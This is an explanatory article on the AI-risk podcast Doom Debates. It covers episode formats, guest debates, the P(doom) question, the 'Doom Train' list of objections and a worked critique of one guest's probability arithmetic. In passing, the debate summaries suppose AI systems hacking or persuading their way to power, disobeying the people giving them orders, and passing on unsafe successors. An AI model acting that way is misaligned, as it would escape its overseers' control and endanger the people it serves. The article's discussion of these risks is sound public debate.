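# How Doom Debates episodes are built: the podcast's format and recurring conventions

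## What Doom Debates is and what kinds of episode it makes

Doom Debates is a YouTube show and podcast about the risk that artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity. Its host, the software entrepreneur Liron Shapira, started it in mid-2024. He puts the chance of extinction at about 50% and spends much of the show arguing with guests who put it lower. In *Why I Started Doom Debates & How to Succeed in AI Risk Communications*, Shapira (2026) told a group of online video makers that he looks for the best-informed guests he can find, asks why they don't put the odds at 50% or more, and tries to change their minds.

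In the same talk, Shapira said the show aims to make more people aware that advanced AI could cause human extinction and to raise the standard of argument about it. He gave the second aim because he thinks society has few places where prominent people must defend a view against someone who disagrees. He could name only the Oxford Union, the Munk Debates, presidential debates and a handful of others. He said he would consider the show a success when well-known people could no longer comfortably ignore an invitation to it, and estimated that it was about 1% of the way there. In August 2026, in *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?*, he combined the two aims into a single mission to lower the probability of doom through public debate.

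The aims conflict somewhat, because a debating forum needs opponents who expect a fair hearing, while an awareness campaign starts from its conclusion. Michaël Rubens Trazzi, another podcaster, raised a version of this problem in 2024 in the comments on the show's fundraising page, *Humanity's forum for high-quality discourse about AI extinction risk*. He feared that pitting doomers against non-doomers could make a technical field look like an apocalyptic cult. Shapira agreed this was a fair point and said he might switch to a name like "AI Safety Roundtable" once each episode drew 50,000 listens. He added that changing a guest's mind was not a goal, since it would rarely happen, but that he would act much as if it were.

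### The basic terms and Shapira's own number

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or beats people at all significant cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, which Shapira often shortens to ASI, means AI far more capable than any human. Alignment is the work of making an AI's goals and behaviour match what people want. A doomer is someone who thinks AI doom is likely, and Shapira calls himself one.

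P(doom) is a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Speakers differ on what counts as doom and on the deadline, which can change the estimate a great deal. In an April 2026 episode, Justin Helps, the science educator behind the YouTube channel Primer, gave a P(doom) of 70% by 2100 but only 5% by 2040.

Shapira's own figure has stayed at about 50%. In *Who Was Liron Shapira BEFORE Doom Debates?*, a December 2023 interview that he later reissued as an episode, he put it at 50% by 2040. In the February 2026 talk he again said about 50%, this time over roughly twenty years, though he expected AI to become uncontrollable much sooner. Both times he added that one could also call it 10% to 90%.

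Critics take the width of that range as proof that Shapira made the number up. He answered in 2023 that anyone who has to make a decision needs a single probability, and that the range reflects several quite different possible futures, such as one in which governments agree to stop AI and one in which everybody races. He also suggested that his critics could reach a rough estimate by starting at 0.01%, which most people would call too low, and raising the number until the objections stop. This is a decent argument against tiny numbers, but it gives little reason to choose 50% over 20%. Shapira more or less accepts that. He said in 2023 that he was happy to leave a person at 10%, and in 2026 that anything below 10% made no sense to him. So although he asks guests why they are not at 50%, he mainly disagrees with people well under 10%.

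Shapira's views come mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who has argued for some twenty years that superintelligent AI would very probably kill everyone. The 2023 interviewer put Yudkowsky's P(doom) at 99.5%. Shapira said his own was lower because, although he accepted the core argument, he was less sure of his grasp of it and so left more room for being wrong. His producer, Ori Nagel, gives a P(doom) of 75%.

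### From Twitter arguments to a show

Shapira had no career in media before Doom Debates. He studied computer science and founded small startups, including a relationship-coaching company he still runs. In *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, a joint episode with the Bayesian Conspiracy podcast, he recalls coming across Yudkowsky's essays in 2007. He assumed humanity had decades to deal with the risk from AI until ChatGPT changed his mind.

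Shapira began on Twitter, where some of his posts about the danger went viral. When he got into an argument, he would sometimes invite the other person to record a video for his personal YouTube channel. He also joined live audio debates on the site. In September 2023, as he recounts in *Doom Debates*, he debated a group of "effective accelerationists", including the pseudonymous Beff Jezos, who hold that speeding up new technology is always the best bet for humanity. He also debated George Hotz, a well-known hacker who had founded a self-driving-car company, a couple of weeks after Yudkowsky did. Some viewers told Shapira that he had done better than Yudkowsky. He had only a small following, but he says these few compliments suggested to him that the idea had potential.

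Listening to other people's podcasts finally pushed Shapira to start his own. He says a guest like the investor Marc Andreessen would dismiss the danger by saying AI is just maths, the host would agree, and Shapira had nowhere to respond. He jokes that "Someone Is Wrong on the Internet" would have made a good title. He first planned to call the show Doom Train, after his list of the points at which a sceptic can leave the argument for doom.

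Shapira at first meant to debate whoever was willing, once a week, as a video version of his Twitter fights. The early catalogue fits that account. The first entry is a debate with Kelvin Santos, and two of the next few debates have titles that give only the question, not the opponent's name. Then came the economist Robin Hanson, the chemist Lee Cronin and Keith Duggar, who co-hosts the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. Shapira told the video makers that these people did not seem to be better debaters than he was, so he decided to seek out top opponents. Later guests included the Nobel laureate Michael Levitt, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi and Vitalik Buterin, a prominent figure in cryptocurrency. In February 2026 he was still hoping to get Andreessen, Steven Pinker and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He also invites little-known people whose ideas he thinks deserve a larger audience.

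### The kinds of episode

The show is named for its debates with guests. In May 2026, as Shapira describes in *Doom Debates!*, the podcast's episode listing, he debated for an hour with an accelerationist who goes by @lumpenspace, who gives a 30% chance that superintelligence will supersede humanity and would be fine with that outcome. They traced their disagreement to how much a superintelligence could do and to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an extremely intelligent AI can pursue any goal. Shapira occasionally moderates a debate between two other people, such as one in 2024 between Holly Elmore and Greg Tanaka on SB 1047, a California bill to regulate AI.

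Shapira does friendly interviews with guests who largely agree with him. He treats debate and interview as a continuous scale, because he has to draw out a position before he can attack it, and he describes many of these conversations as about 80% interview and 20% debate. The episode with Helps is typical. Both men have a high P(doom), but they argued over how soon AGI will arrive.

In a reaction episode, Shapira goes through someone's recorded or written argument and answers it in their absence. MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Doom Debates* lists a typical one from October 2024, a 73-minute response to a podcast interview with Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who regards AI as a normal technology like the internet.

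In early question-and-answer episodes, listeners sent in their questions. By 2026 these episodes had become live call-in shows. The 28 April 2026 episode ran for over two hours and included a segment of about 35 minutes with a caller named Will Lancer, who asked whether Yudkowsky's thesis is credible.

The livestreams are looser. Shapira opened the 1 May livestream, *Who Paid $10,000 to Debate Yudkowsky?* (2026), by saying that he and Nagel would read Twitter. They covered a forthcoming Yudkowsky debate, Bernie Sanders on AI risk, Google's share price and a live coding demonstration.

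Cross-posted appearances are Shapira's interviews on other people's programmes, which he republishes in his own feed. For example, the French YouTube channel The Flares interviewed him in December 2024, and he republished the conversation the same month. He also releases old recordings as episodes, including the 2023 debate with Beff Jezos and others.

A few productions fit none of these kinds: short explainers, "man on the street" episodes, and a debate before a live audience at the 2026 LessOnline conference. Rephonic's *Doom Debates!* describes the debate as modelled on Jubilee's "Surrounded" videos.

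### The 2024 catalogue, counted

Doom Debates' *Sitemap* for 2024 has 54 entries. Most are easy to classify from their titles, and MyPodcastData's descriptions help with several of the others. For example, an episode on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson is a reaction, although its title doesn't include the word "reacts".

| Kind | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Guest debate | 15 | Lee Cronin |
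| Reaction, with "Reacts" in the title | 13 | Arvind Narayanan |
| Other reaction to one person | 4 | Scott Aaronson |
| Round-up of Twitter disputes | 2 | "Doom Tiffs #1" |
| Listener questions | 5 | "AI Doom Q&A" |
| Interview | 3 | Two Stop AI protesters |
| Appearance elsewhere | 2 | The Flares |
| Preparation for, or review of, the Hanson debate | 3 | Shapira arguing against doom |
| Solo episode, or unclear from the title | 7 | "15-Minute Intro to AI Doom" |

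Someone else might move two or three entries between rows, but the show would still have made more reactions than debates in its first half-year. The count here is at least 19 reactions of various kinds and 15 debates. Trazzi had noticed the imbalance by August. Shapira replied that reactions were easier to make and did not need the other person's consent, and he forecast about two reactions or solo episodes a week and a debate every fortnight. Debates came out at about that rate, but reactions and solo episodes came out at roughly half the rate he had forecast.

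The mix of episodes looks different in 2026. Play Podcasts' *Doom Debates!*, a directory page from early June, lists eleven items for May. Five are Friday livestreams, which don't appear in the 2024 titles. Three are debates, with @lumpenspace, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and the exercise scientist Mike Israetel. The rest are an old interview, an episode criticizing the investor Martin Casado, and a notice about a debate on Shapira's other channel. One month is a small sample, and call-in shows had been regular earlier in the spring. Still, Shapira used to go through other people's posts and answer them in reaction episodes, and he now seems to do much of this live with Nagel.

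### Output and audience

Play Podcasts listed 167 episodes in early June 2026, 42 of them from that year. Those 42 came out over about 23 weeks, a little under two a week, which is close to the 2024 rate but lower than the several a week the directory describes. Later in June, Rephonic listed 170 episodes and a twice-weekly schedule. The median episode lasts 1 hour 17 minutes, and most run between 50 minutes and just under two hours. The May livestreams were longer, with four of the five running over two hours.

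In August 2024, two months after Doom Debates launched on 19 June, its YouTube channel had 640 subscribers and a total of 5,800 hours watched. By 3 September 2026, the show had over 20,000 hours watched a month on YouTube and over 10,000 podcast downloads a month, according to its fundraising page. Nearly all its funding comes from viewers, who had given more than $250,000, including $200,000 from a single donor. Production costs $150,000 a year, mostly for Nagel's salary, and Shapira takes no pay.

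Growth has been slower than Shapira hoped. In the Bayesian Conspiracy episode, recorded before March 2026, he put the audience at 30,000 watch-hours a month, doubling about every three months. If every one of the 10,000 monthly downloads played to the end of a median-length episode, podcast listeners would add about 13,000 hours to the September YouTube figure, bringing the total to only slightly above 30,000. The fundraising page estimates that Dwarkesh Podcast, a leading interview show on AI, has about 25 times as much watching and listening time. In February 2026 Shapira said that 96% of his YouTube viewers were men.

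## Preparing and running a guest debate, from the invitation to the closing P(doom)

Shapira looks for guests on Twitter, because the people he wants to debate are already arguing there. He told the video makers in February 2026 that when he sees two of them disagreeing in a thread, he reposts the exchange and invites them both to debate on the show. He and Nagel also make images styled like trading cards, with a person's photo and the word "Invited" in giant letters. They post these publicly and hope for a hundred or so likes, which would make the invitation harder to ignore. About 10% of the people they invite accept, and Shapira said the share was rising. He had also tweeted at Sam Altman and at Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and got no reply. He said women are hard to book because the few in the field get more requests.

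### Preparation and the first minute

About half the episodes take a lot of preparation. To prepare for Noah Smith, an economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, Shapira loaded thousands of words of Smith's posts into his podcast player. He often listens to eight hours or more of material in the week before a recording. He turns his notes into a long outline full of quotations so that he can read guests' own words back to them and ask what they meant. In the joint episode with the Bayesian Conspiracy, Shapira said Robin Hanson was one of the three guests he had prepared for most. When a guest works in a field he can't learn in a week, he asks the guest to help draft the outline and then edits it, which gives the guest some say in what they discuss.

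The episode with Destiny took much less work. Destiny, whose real name is Steven Bonnell, is a political streamer with millions of followers, and he had no settled view on AI. Shapira's notes were mostly the argument for doom that he walks everybody through.

Shapira says more than half of viewers leave during the first minute of an episode, so he and Nagel spend a couple of hours on the opening teaser, out of about twelve hours' editing for a typical episode. This editing can remove context from a guest's remarks, as in the teaser for Shapira's *Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End*. It begins with Shapira asking for Destiny's P(doom), then cuts to Destiny saying that AI might generate things no human mind could contemplate, a remark he made about ten minutes later in the conversation on another subject. Later in the teaser, Destiny puts his optimism at 90%. In the full conversation, he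 was 90% confident that people would get AI under control after a serious warning incident, but the teaser leaves out that condition.

### Drawing out a position

Shapira sees no firm line between a debate and an interview because he spends most of an episode finding out what the guest thinks. He said that when he agrees with a guest, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, he helps them make their points and discusses disagreements as they arise.

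With an opponent, Shapira does much the same for longer. He estimates that over half of what he says in a debate restates the guest's view, or what it would imply in a hypothetical case, which the guest can correct. Establishing that view can take the whole two hours, and he explains why he disagrees only afterward. His questions tend to follow the two halves of his own argument, which he put to Justin Helps as whether AI can kill us and, if it can, whether it will.

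The restating doesn't always go well. When Smith came back in March 2026 for *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, Shapira misread him several times, and Smith told him to "solicit my explanation instead of attempt to guess and check". The corrections did bring out an unusual position. Smith worries most about people who use obedient AI for terrible ends, such as an angry teenager who orders a set of engineered viruses. He is therefore reassured when AI agents disobey, partly because they might refuse such an order and partly because small failures warn everyone early.

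### The debate with Destiny

Shapira began by asking Destiny for a wild guess at the chance that no humans would be left in a hundred years, whether because of AI or anything else. Destiny put it below 1%, and gave less than 5% for a catastrophe that killed more than 90% of people. Shapira then played a 2017 clip in which Destiny said experts thought advanced AI was thirty to fifty years off. Destiny agreed that progress had been faster than people expected.

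They hardly disagreed for some time after that. Destiny thought AI could far surpass human brains, which evolved for survival and reproduction. He accepted that it could hack or persuade its way to power. He also rejected the idea that an intelligent AI would share human morality, pointing out that intelligent humans farm animals. Shapira asked why, then, he wouldn't give doom even a 1% chance in the next ten years. Destiny said he was "literally just kind of vibing it out" and hadn't yet seen an AI do anything that looked like a threat to humanity.

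When Shapira pressed him, Destiny came up with a better argument. He said people recognized the danger of nuclear weapons after two bombs and might do the same with AI. Data centres use a lot of power and give off heat, so governments could find them and, if necessary, bomb them. Shapira replied that people who like their AI and make money from it will resist switching it off. He also doubted that a superintelligence would need a data centre for long. A human brain runs on about twenty watts, so he thinks a 2026 MacBook will be enough to run one. Destiny said he had no reason to disagree, but he could have objected that the brain's efficiency is evidence only that such a machine is physically possible and tells us little about how soon anyone will build one.

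Destiny then asked for the best case on the other side. Shapira named Amodei's hope that developers can shape their AIs' personalities, but argued that AIs built to do whatever works will beat the ones with pleasant characters. He added that a well-behaved AI such as Anthropic's Claude might write a more profitable successor for a user without passing on its good character.

Towards the end, Destiny gave a 15–25% chance of a serious warning incident within five to ten years, and was 90% confident that people would then get AI under control. Neither man multiplied these figures, but together they imply a 1.5–2.5% chance of a warning followed by failure, not counting doom without a warning. That is already above the 1% he had refused earlier.

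At the hour mark, Shapira asked for the chance of AI doom in the next twenty years, and Destiny said he would "up it to five percent". Destiny didn't name an argument that had moved him. In his closing remarks, he said his view was broadly the same and that a destructive AI incident would raise his number by twenty or thirty points. The question had also changed, from total extinction in a century to a more loosely defined doom in two decades, and Shapira had suggested 1%, then "a few percent", before asking again. I count this as a real but soft update, since Destiny may have been partly accommodating a persistent host out of courtesy.

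### What is standard in the running order

Michael Timothy Bennett, an AI researcher with his own formal theory of intelligence, debated Shapira in December 2025. Bennett has a tiny P(doom) because he expects superintelligence to be short of resources and inclined to cooperate. The timestamps in the *Doom Debates* listing on Castbox, a podcast directory, correspond to those for Destiny's episode as follows.

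| Part of the episode | Destiny | Bennett |
|---|---|---|
| Teaser | 0:00 | 0:00 |
| Introduction | 1:16 | 1:41 |
| P(doom) question | 2:54 | 4:33 |
| Guest's own views | 4:46 | 10:51 |
| Argument about doom | 11:04 | 59:47 |
| Second request for P(doom) | 59:37 | none listed |
| Closing recap | 1:04:19 | 1:49:10 |

The two episodes start and end in much the same way, but the middle depends on the guest's ideas. Bennett's theory took up nearly fifty minutes, including an argument over whether Einstein is smarter than a rock, before the discussion turned to doom. The closing request for a P(doom) number seems to be optional.

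Even the opening P(doom) question can come late. Kevin Zhu, who founded an AI research programme, didn't get it until almost 27 minutes into Shapira's *He Leads a Top AI Research Program*. Michael Levitt got it after 34 minutes, and Max Tegmark and Dean Ball, who debated each other over a ban on superintelligence, got it after more than an hour.

### The P(doom) question

A song in which robots sing "What's your P(Doom)?" introduces the question. By asking it early, Shapira learns how far apart he and the guest are and gets a baseline in case he asks again. In *Richard Hanania vs. Liron Shapira*, he announced his 2025 debate with Hanania, a political writer, as a chance to see whether either man could change the other's P(doom). He asked for Hanania's after three and a half minutes.

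The P(doom) question is loosely worded. When Destiny asked whether it covered only AI, and over what period, Shapira told him that doom has a variable definition, roughly the permanent end of humanity's future, and that he could interpret the question however he wanted. Later in the conversation, Shapira asked about ten years, then twenty, and gave his own estimate of 50% over twenty-five years.

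Shapira doesn't much mind where a guest's P(doom) falls between 10% and 90% because, as he told Destiny, 20% and 80% call for similar policies. In *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, he introduces Miles as "firmly in the 10-90% P(Doom) range". He is less sure about the lower limit. He welcomed Destiny's 5% as the bottom of the "sane zone", then wondered whether it was outside. He also conceded that at 5% it starts to be rational to continue with AI development for the benefits.

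Simple arithmetic shows why the threshold is hard to set. Let p be the probability of doom, D how bad doom would be and U how good success would be, both compared with not building superintelligence. The gamble has a positive expected value if p × D is less than (1 − p) × U, or if D/U is less than (1 − p)/p. That limit is 19 when p is 5%, 4 when p is 20%, and a quarter when p is 80%. Someone who thinks doom is twice as bad as success is good should therefore go ahead at 20% and stop at 80%. At either probability, people should go ahead if they think doom is less than a quarter as bad as success is good, and stop if they think it is more than four times as bad. Shapira clearly thinks it is more than four times as bad, since he counts the loss of the whole future, but then he may have set his threshold too high. The game developer Casey Muratori, who finds even a 0.1% risk unacceptable, pressed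 him on this in August 2026 by asking whether he would drive to work if a crash would destroy all of humanity, and Shapira admitted that he wouldn't.

### Objections to asking for a number

Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, hosts of the podcast Increments, question whether P(doom) means anything. They debated this with Shapira for nearly three hours in Doom Debates' *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?* (2024). Shapira took the Bayesian side, which treats a probability as a degree of belief that should rise or fall with the evidence. His opponents followed the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people propose explanations and try to refute them. Popper thought a good theory makes strong claims about the world. Stronger claims can be wrong in more ways, which makes them less probable, so scientists can't simply be looking for probable theories. On this view, a critic should attack the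 explanation of how doom would happen, and a percentage adds nothing to that explanation.

Shapira likes to answer with prediction markets, where people bet on future events. He told another interviewer in 2025 that when a market gives something a 70% chance, it happens about 70% of the time. He and his opponents spent the last half-hour of their debate on markets. Masrani cited data suggesting that forecasts become unreliable more than a year ahead, which is a serious problem for a twenty-year forecast of something that can happen only once. The episode notes also link to sources for the claim that superforecasters, forecasters with excellent records on shorter-range questions, put doom below 1%. If Shapira relies on forecasters' track records, he has to explain why he disagrees with them here. But the Popperian objection also rules out a confident 0.1%, so it doesn't help people who think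 the risk is negligible.

The debate can go ahead even if the guest has no P(doom). Devin Elliot, a software engineer and former professional snowboarder, told Shapira in December 2025 that he didn't have one. They argued for over an hour and found a clear disagreement about when superintelligence would arrive. Shapira expected it within a decade, while Elliot thought it was a thousand years away.

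Princeton computer scientist Sayash Kapoor argues more narrowly that these probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy. Shapira replied in a reaction episode, comparing AI with an asteroid impact. The comparison partly favours Kapoor, because astronomers can estimate impact rates from craters and orbits, but nobody has a record of past superintelligences.

Smith's account of his own figure also supports Kapoor. He asked several AI models for an estimate, and they started at about 1.5% but reached 10% after he "badgered" them. He also looked at a 2023 study in which forecasters' answers clustered near 0% and near 10%, and decided it was best to act as if the second group were right. But Smith told Shapira that the gap between 10% and 50% made no meaningful difference to the direction policy should take. If he's right, policymakers need only judge that the risk isn't small, which is easier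 to defend than any exact number.

Guests also mean different things by doom. In December 2025 Smith gave 0.1% for human extinction. In March 2026 he gave 10%, but that included the collapse of civilization, probably with survivors. He said he would previously have put collapse at perhaps 1%, so the tenfold rise in the episode's title is about right, rather than the hundredfold rise from 0.1% to 10%. When Shapira suggested 5% for a collapse from which people never recover, Smith said he couldn't give a useful figure.

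Shapira deals with the problem by working out the definition in conversation. This works well enough for people who listen to the whole episode, but much less well for those who see only a number in a title. He discussed the problem in a December 2025 call-in show, in a segment called "Should I Reframe the P(Doom) Question?", but kept using the old wording with both Destiny and Smith.

Finally, some people think the phrase cheapens the subject, and others use it to make fun of doomers. Shapira responded by making it the show's slogan. He sees showmanship as part of the job and has dressed up as a "Logic Cop" to point out flaws in people's reasoning. The numbers can alarm people. In September 2026, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as millions of people learned that AI researchers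 put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. But those people didn't learn the odds from the show's jingle, so the critics may still be right that the song cheapens the subject.

### How often guests update

Guests rarely change their P(doom). In the joint episode, Shapira said that there was usually a "zero point update", with one exception of five percentage points in an episode he had yet to release. He presumably meant Liam Robins, a student who went from 3% to 8% in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*. Levitt also moved towards Shapira on air in December 2025, when he admitted that he hadn't thought of Shapira's counterarguments before, and Destiny did so later. That makes three guests, on a show that held 15 debates in 2024 alone. There may be others, but probably not many, because Shapira tends to announce these changes in his episode titles.

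Smith's rise differs from these three because he had changed his mind before he came back on the show. Shapira still celebrated it as a rare case of a prominent thinker doing so. Smith had noticed that AI agents could follow orders faithfully for long stretches, which made him more afraid of the people giving the orders. He gave Yudkowsky no credit for this and complained that Yudkowsky's focus on superintelligence had kept him from thinking about likelier dangers. Smith and Shapira also had trouble establishing that Smith had changed his estimate. Asked what he would have said a year earlier, Smith replied "probably about ten percent", and they needed several minutes to work out that he meant with the information he has now.

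Shapira used to dismiss the danger that people could gradually lose economic power as AI takes over their work. He credits David Duvenaud, an earlier guest, with persuading him that it could happen.

An hour may be too short to change a guest's mind. Eneasz Brodski, who co-hosts the Bayesian Conspiracy, recalled that he gave up his religious beliefs over months of argument. If that is typical, Shapira would have to ask his guests again much later to find out what effect he had.

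### Host, opponent and editor

Shapira argues one side of the debate, chooses most of the questions and has the recording edited afterwards. He also judges his guests' answers. When Destiny put his P(doom) at 5%, Shapira cheered and told him he was now "at least sane". After the 2024 debate with Hanson, who put the probability of doom below 1%, Shapira recommended in *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk* that casual readers start with his own highlights and analysis.

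Shapira does leave in material that makes him look bad. When Smith told him he was no good at asking about conditional probabilities, Shapira answered that they could cut and reorder the recording. The published version keeps the complaint, and its teaser is Smith calling Shapira's record on policy "pathetic". Guests can also publish their own copy, as Chugg and Masrani did with *Is P(doom) meaningful?*. The debate between Tegmark and Ball avoided much of the problem because each made opening and closing statements and Shapira didn't have to argue a side.

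Even with fairer editing, the guests would still be self-selected. Roughly nine in ten of the people Shapira invites don't come on the show, and those who do may well be more confident than average or fonder of arguing. The three guests who changed their views were a student, a scientist from another field and a streamer who said he hadn't read deeply on the subject. None of them had spent years defending a low estimate, unlike Hanson, who had done so since his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. These changes are some evidence that Shapira can persuade people whose views are still forming, but he has had much less visible success with committed opponents.

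## The Doom Train: finding where a guest disagrees

Guests rarely change their P(doom), so Shapira also values a debate for showing exactly where a guest disagrees with him. In the joint episode with the Bayesian Conspiracy, he said everyone has their own combination of beliefs about AI risk, which he called "doom DNA", and that he had pictured the show as a catalogue of these combinations. He identifies a guest's beliefs with the Doom Train, a list of claims that each contradict part of the argument for doom. A guest who accepts a claim "gets off" at that stop, while a guest who rejects them all reaches the end of the line, where P(doom) is high.

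Shapira was already using the phrase in July 2024, when he set out to learn where the software engineer Tilek Mamutov "gets off the doom train". He published the full list of stops on 7 June 2025, in an episode that covers 83 of them in 28 minutes. Its chapters begin with the same broad claims that he put to an audience that month at Manifest, a forecasting conference. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) lists all eleven of these claims.

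| Stop | Claim | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AGI isn't coming soon | AI will take a long time to match people at all significant cognitive tasks |
| 2 | AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | The cleverest people are already near the limit |
| 3 | AI won't be a physical threat | Software can't hurt anyone, or people can unplug it |
| 4 | Intelligence yields moral goodness | A very intelligent AI will work out what is right and do it |
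| 5 | We have a safe AI development process | Developers or governments will catch a dangerous AI in time |
| 6 | AI capabilities will rise at a manageable pace | People will have time to respond to each new danger |
| 7 | AI won't try to conquer the universe | It will have no goals of its own, or only harmless ones |
| 8 | Superalignment is a tractable problem | Researchers can make a superintelligence do what people want |
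| 9 | Once we solve superalignment, we'll enjoy peace | People won't use obedient superintelligences to fight or oppress each other |
| 10 | Unaligned ASI will spare us | It will keep people alive, perhaps to trade with them or study them |
| 11 | AI doomerism is bad epistemology | Nobody can reason validly about the end of the world in this way |

Shapira admits that the list is more of a lattice than a train. Stop 9 matters only to someone who accepts stop 8, because superintelligences must be made obedient before their obedience can keep the peace. Accepting stop 8 doesn't rule out doom. Roko Mijic, a longtime member of the AI safety community who appeared in a March 2025 episode, thinks alignment is easy but that fighting over superintelligence could still destroy humanity. Stop 11 differs from the rest because it has no bearing on what AI will do.

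### How a guest rides it

In the full procedure, Shapira reads out each claim and the guest gives the probability that it is true. He moves on if the answer is near his own and argues if it isn't. When Shapira did this in July 2025 with the student Liam Robins, the first three stops took less than a minute. They then spent nearly ten minutes on stop 4, which Robins gave a 30% probability and Shapira 2%.

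Robins thought there might be objective moral truths that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover. He noted that human moral codes have become more universal over time, and guessed that at least 95% of the smartest people are decent. Shapira asked how a brain made of atoms could detect a moral truth. He said people evolved morality because cooperation benefited them, and that a few psychopaths survive by exploiting everyone else's trust. He argued that an AI that didn't depend on people would have no such reason to cooperate. Robins agreed that an extremely intelligent psychopath was possible, which narrowed their disagreement from whether AI will be good to how likely developers are to build such a psychopath. Robins said Shapira could plausibly argue him down to 20% or even 15%, but that he would first want to hear from someone who believed the claim.

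Some guests bring their own stops. Shapira spent over forty minutes of his debate with Richard Hanania on seven objections, after Hanania had written an essay explaining where he gets off the train. One objection, that superintelligent AIs would keep each other in check, doesn't clearly match any of the eleven stops. With Michael Timothy Bennett, Shapira waited until 24 minutes into their argument about doom to bring up the Doom Train, then gave it a twenty-minute segment subtitled "Identifying The Cruxes of Disagreement". A crux is a point that would change someone's conclusion if it were settled the other way.

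Off the show, Shapira usually lets people raise objections in any order. Steven Zuber, who co-hosts the Bayesian Conspiracy, does much the same at parties. He said everyone he had talked to got off at one of the stops.

### Adding up Robins's stops

Robins had already written out his answers in June 2025, after debating Shapira at Manifest. The table shows how likely he thought each claim was, then and later.

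| Stop | June 2025 | July 2025 episode | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI isn't soon | 15% | 15% | 5% |
| 2. Limit near human level | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3. No physical threat | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 4. Moral goodness | 30% | 30%, argued down to 15–20% | 15% |
| 5 and 6. Safe process and pace | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| 7. No conquest | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 8. Superalignment | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 9. Peace | 80% | 80% | 80% |
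| 10. Mercy | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| **P(doom) from the stops** | 30.63% | 37.5% | 42.22% |
| **Final P(doom)** | 2.76% | 3.38% before, 8% after | 17.42% |

He treated stops 5 and 6 as a single question, whether people would stop a misaligned AI in time, and did not give a number for stop 11.

The obvious way to combine the June figures is to multiply his chances of staying on the train, leaving out stop 9. That gives 0.85 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.99, or about 18%, which is well short of 30.63%. Robins used a flowchart instead, and his published totals fit one in which humanity can also come to grief with an AI that isn't hostile:

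- The chance of AI far beyond human level is 0.85 × 0.99 = 84.15%.
- The chance that this AI is also dangerous, amoral, bent on conquest and unaligned is 84.15% × 0.99 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 23.33%.
- The chance that nobody stops such an AI and it spares no one is 23.33% × 0.80 × 0.99 = 18.47%.
- The chance that a far-superhuman AI isn't hostile but peace fails anyway is (84.15% − 23.33%) × 0.20 = 12.16%.

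The last two lines add up to 30.64%, which matches his total apart from rounding. The same steps give 37.54% for the July figures and 42.22% for the August 2026 figures. They also reproduce his split of the remaining probability between narrow escapes and safe outcomes.

About two-fifths of Robins's original doom estimate therefore came from worlds where the AI wasn't hostile. That share depends on his 80% for stop 9, which he said was based on vibes. In June he had defined that figure as the chance of a utopian future, but a future can fall short of utopia without being doom. The flowchart also gives an AI that is morally good by nature the same one-in-five chance of ending badly, which is hard to reconcile with stop 4.

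The rise from 30.63% to 37.5% came from a change Robins made at stop 7 before the recording. He had divided his 50% into three possibilities: 2% for an AI with no goals of its own, 40% for one that is aligned by default, and 8% for one with odd but modest goals, like a monk content to think in a cave. After reading an Anthropic paper on misaligned behaviour in AI agents, he cut the 40% to 15%. Shapira would have counted alignment by default under stop 8, but Robins kept it separate to distinguish an AI that turns out well without much effort from one that researchers have to work hard to align.

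### The Bayes factors

Robins thought his 37.5% figure was too high because it left out three reasons for optimism: past predictions of doom had failed, superforecasters put the risk very low, and insiders at AI companies and in government seemed unworried. He expressed these as "Bayes factors" of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.6. Their product is 0.09, and 37.5% × 0.09 is 3.38%. The same adjustment in his first version lowered 30.63% to 2.76%.

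The arithmetic is wrong because a Bayes factor multiplies odds, not probabilities. It measures how much more likely some evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 37.5% corresponds to odds of 0.375/0.625, or 0.6. Multiplying by 0.09 gives odds of 0.054, which is a probability of 5.1%. Under Robins's method, someone whose stops implied a 100% chance of doom would still finish at 9%, and evidence with a factor of 3 in favour of doom would have raised his own 37.5% to 112.5%.

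On the show, Shapira explained the rule about odds, but neither man applied it to the total. Shapira was more bothered by the choice of factors. All three lowered P(doom), and he thought they could brainstorm others that would raise it again.

They took the factors one at a time. On the failed predictions, Shapira asked what people would observe before 2027 if humanity were going to die out that year. They would see an unbroken record of survival, just as they would if humanity were safe, which implies a Bayes factor of 1. Robins conceded that the failed predictions weren't proper Bayesian evidence, but raised the factor only from 0.75 to 0.8.

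The superforecaster factor was based on a 2023 study with an average P(doom) of 0.12%. Shapira replied that Samotsvety, a leading forecasting group, had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 32%. He could also have objected that the 0.12% came from forecasters the researchers had sought out for their scepticism about AI risk. Robins doubled the superforecaster factor to 0.4, by far the largest change of the three.

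On the insiders, Shapira read praise from former US security officials for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares. Robins had dismissed Ben Bernanke's endorsement, but one from a former director at the White House National Security Council led him to raise the factor from 0.6 to 0.7.

The new factors multiply to 0.224, and 37.5% × 0.224 is 8.4%, which Robins announced as "8%". A correct calculation with odds gives a P(doom) of about 12%, still more than double the earlier 5.1%. He doesn't seem to have included his concession on stop 4, which would have brought the final figure to about 9%.

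So the entire rise came from adjustments that aren't on the Doom Train. The stops alone had put Robins at 37.5%, well inside what Shapira calls the sane zone. Going through them was still useful, because it showed that the two men mainly disagreed about when to defer to experts. They spent half an hour on that, slightly longer than on all eleven stops. Shapira concluded that the adjustments should have been stops too.

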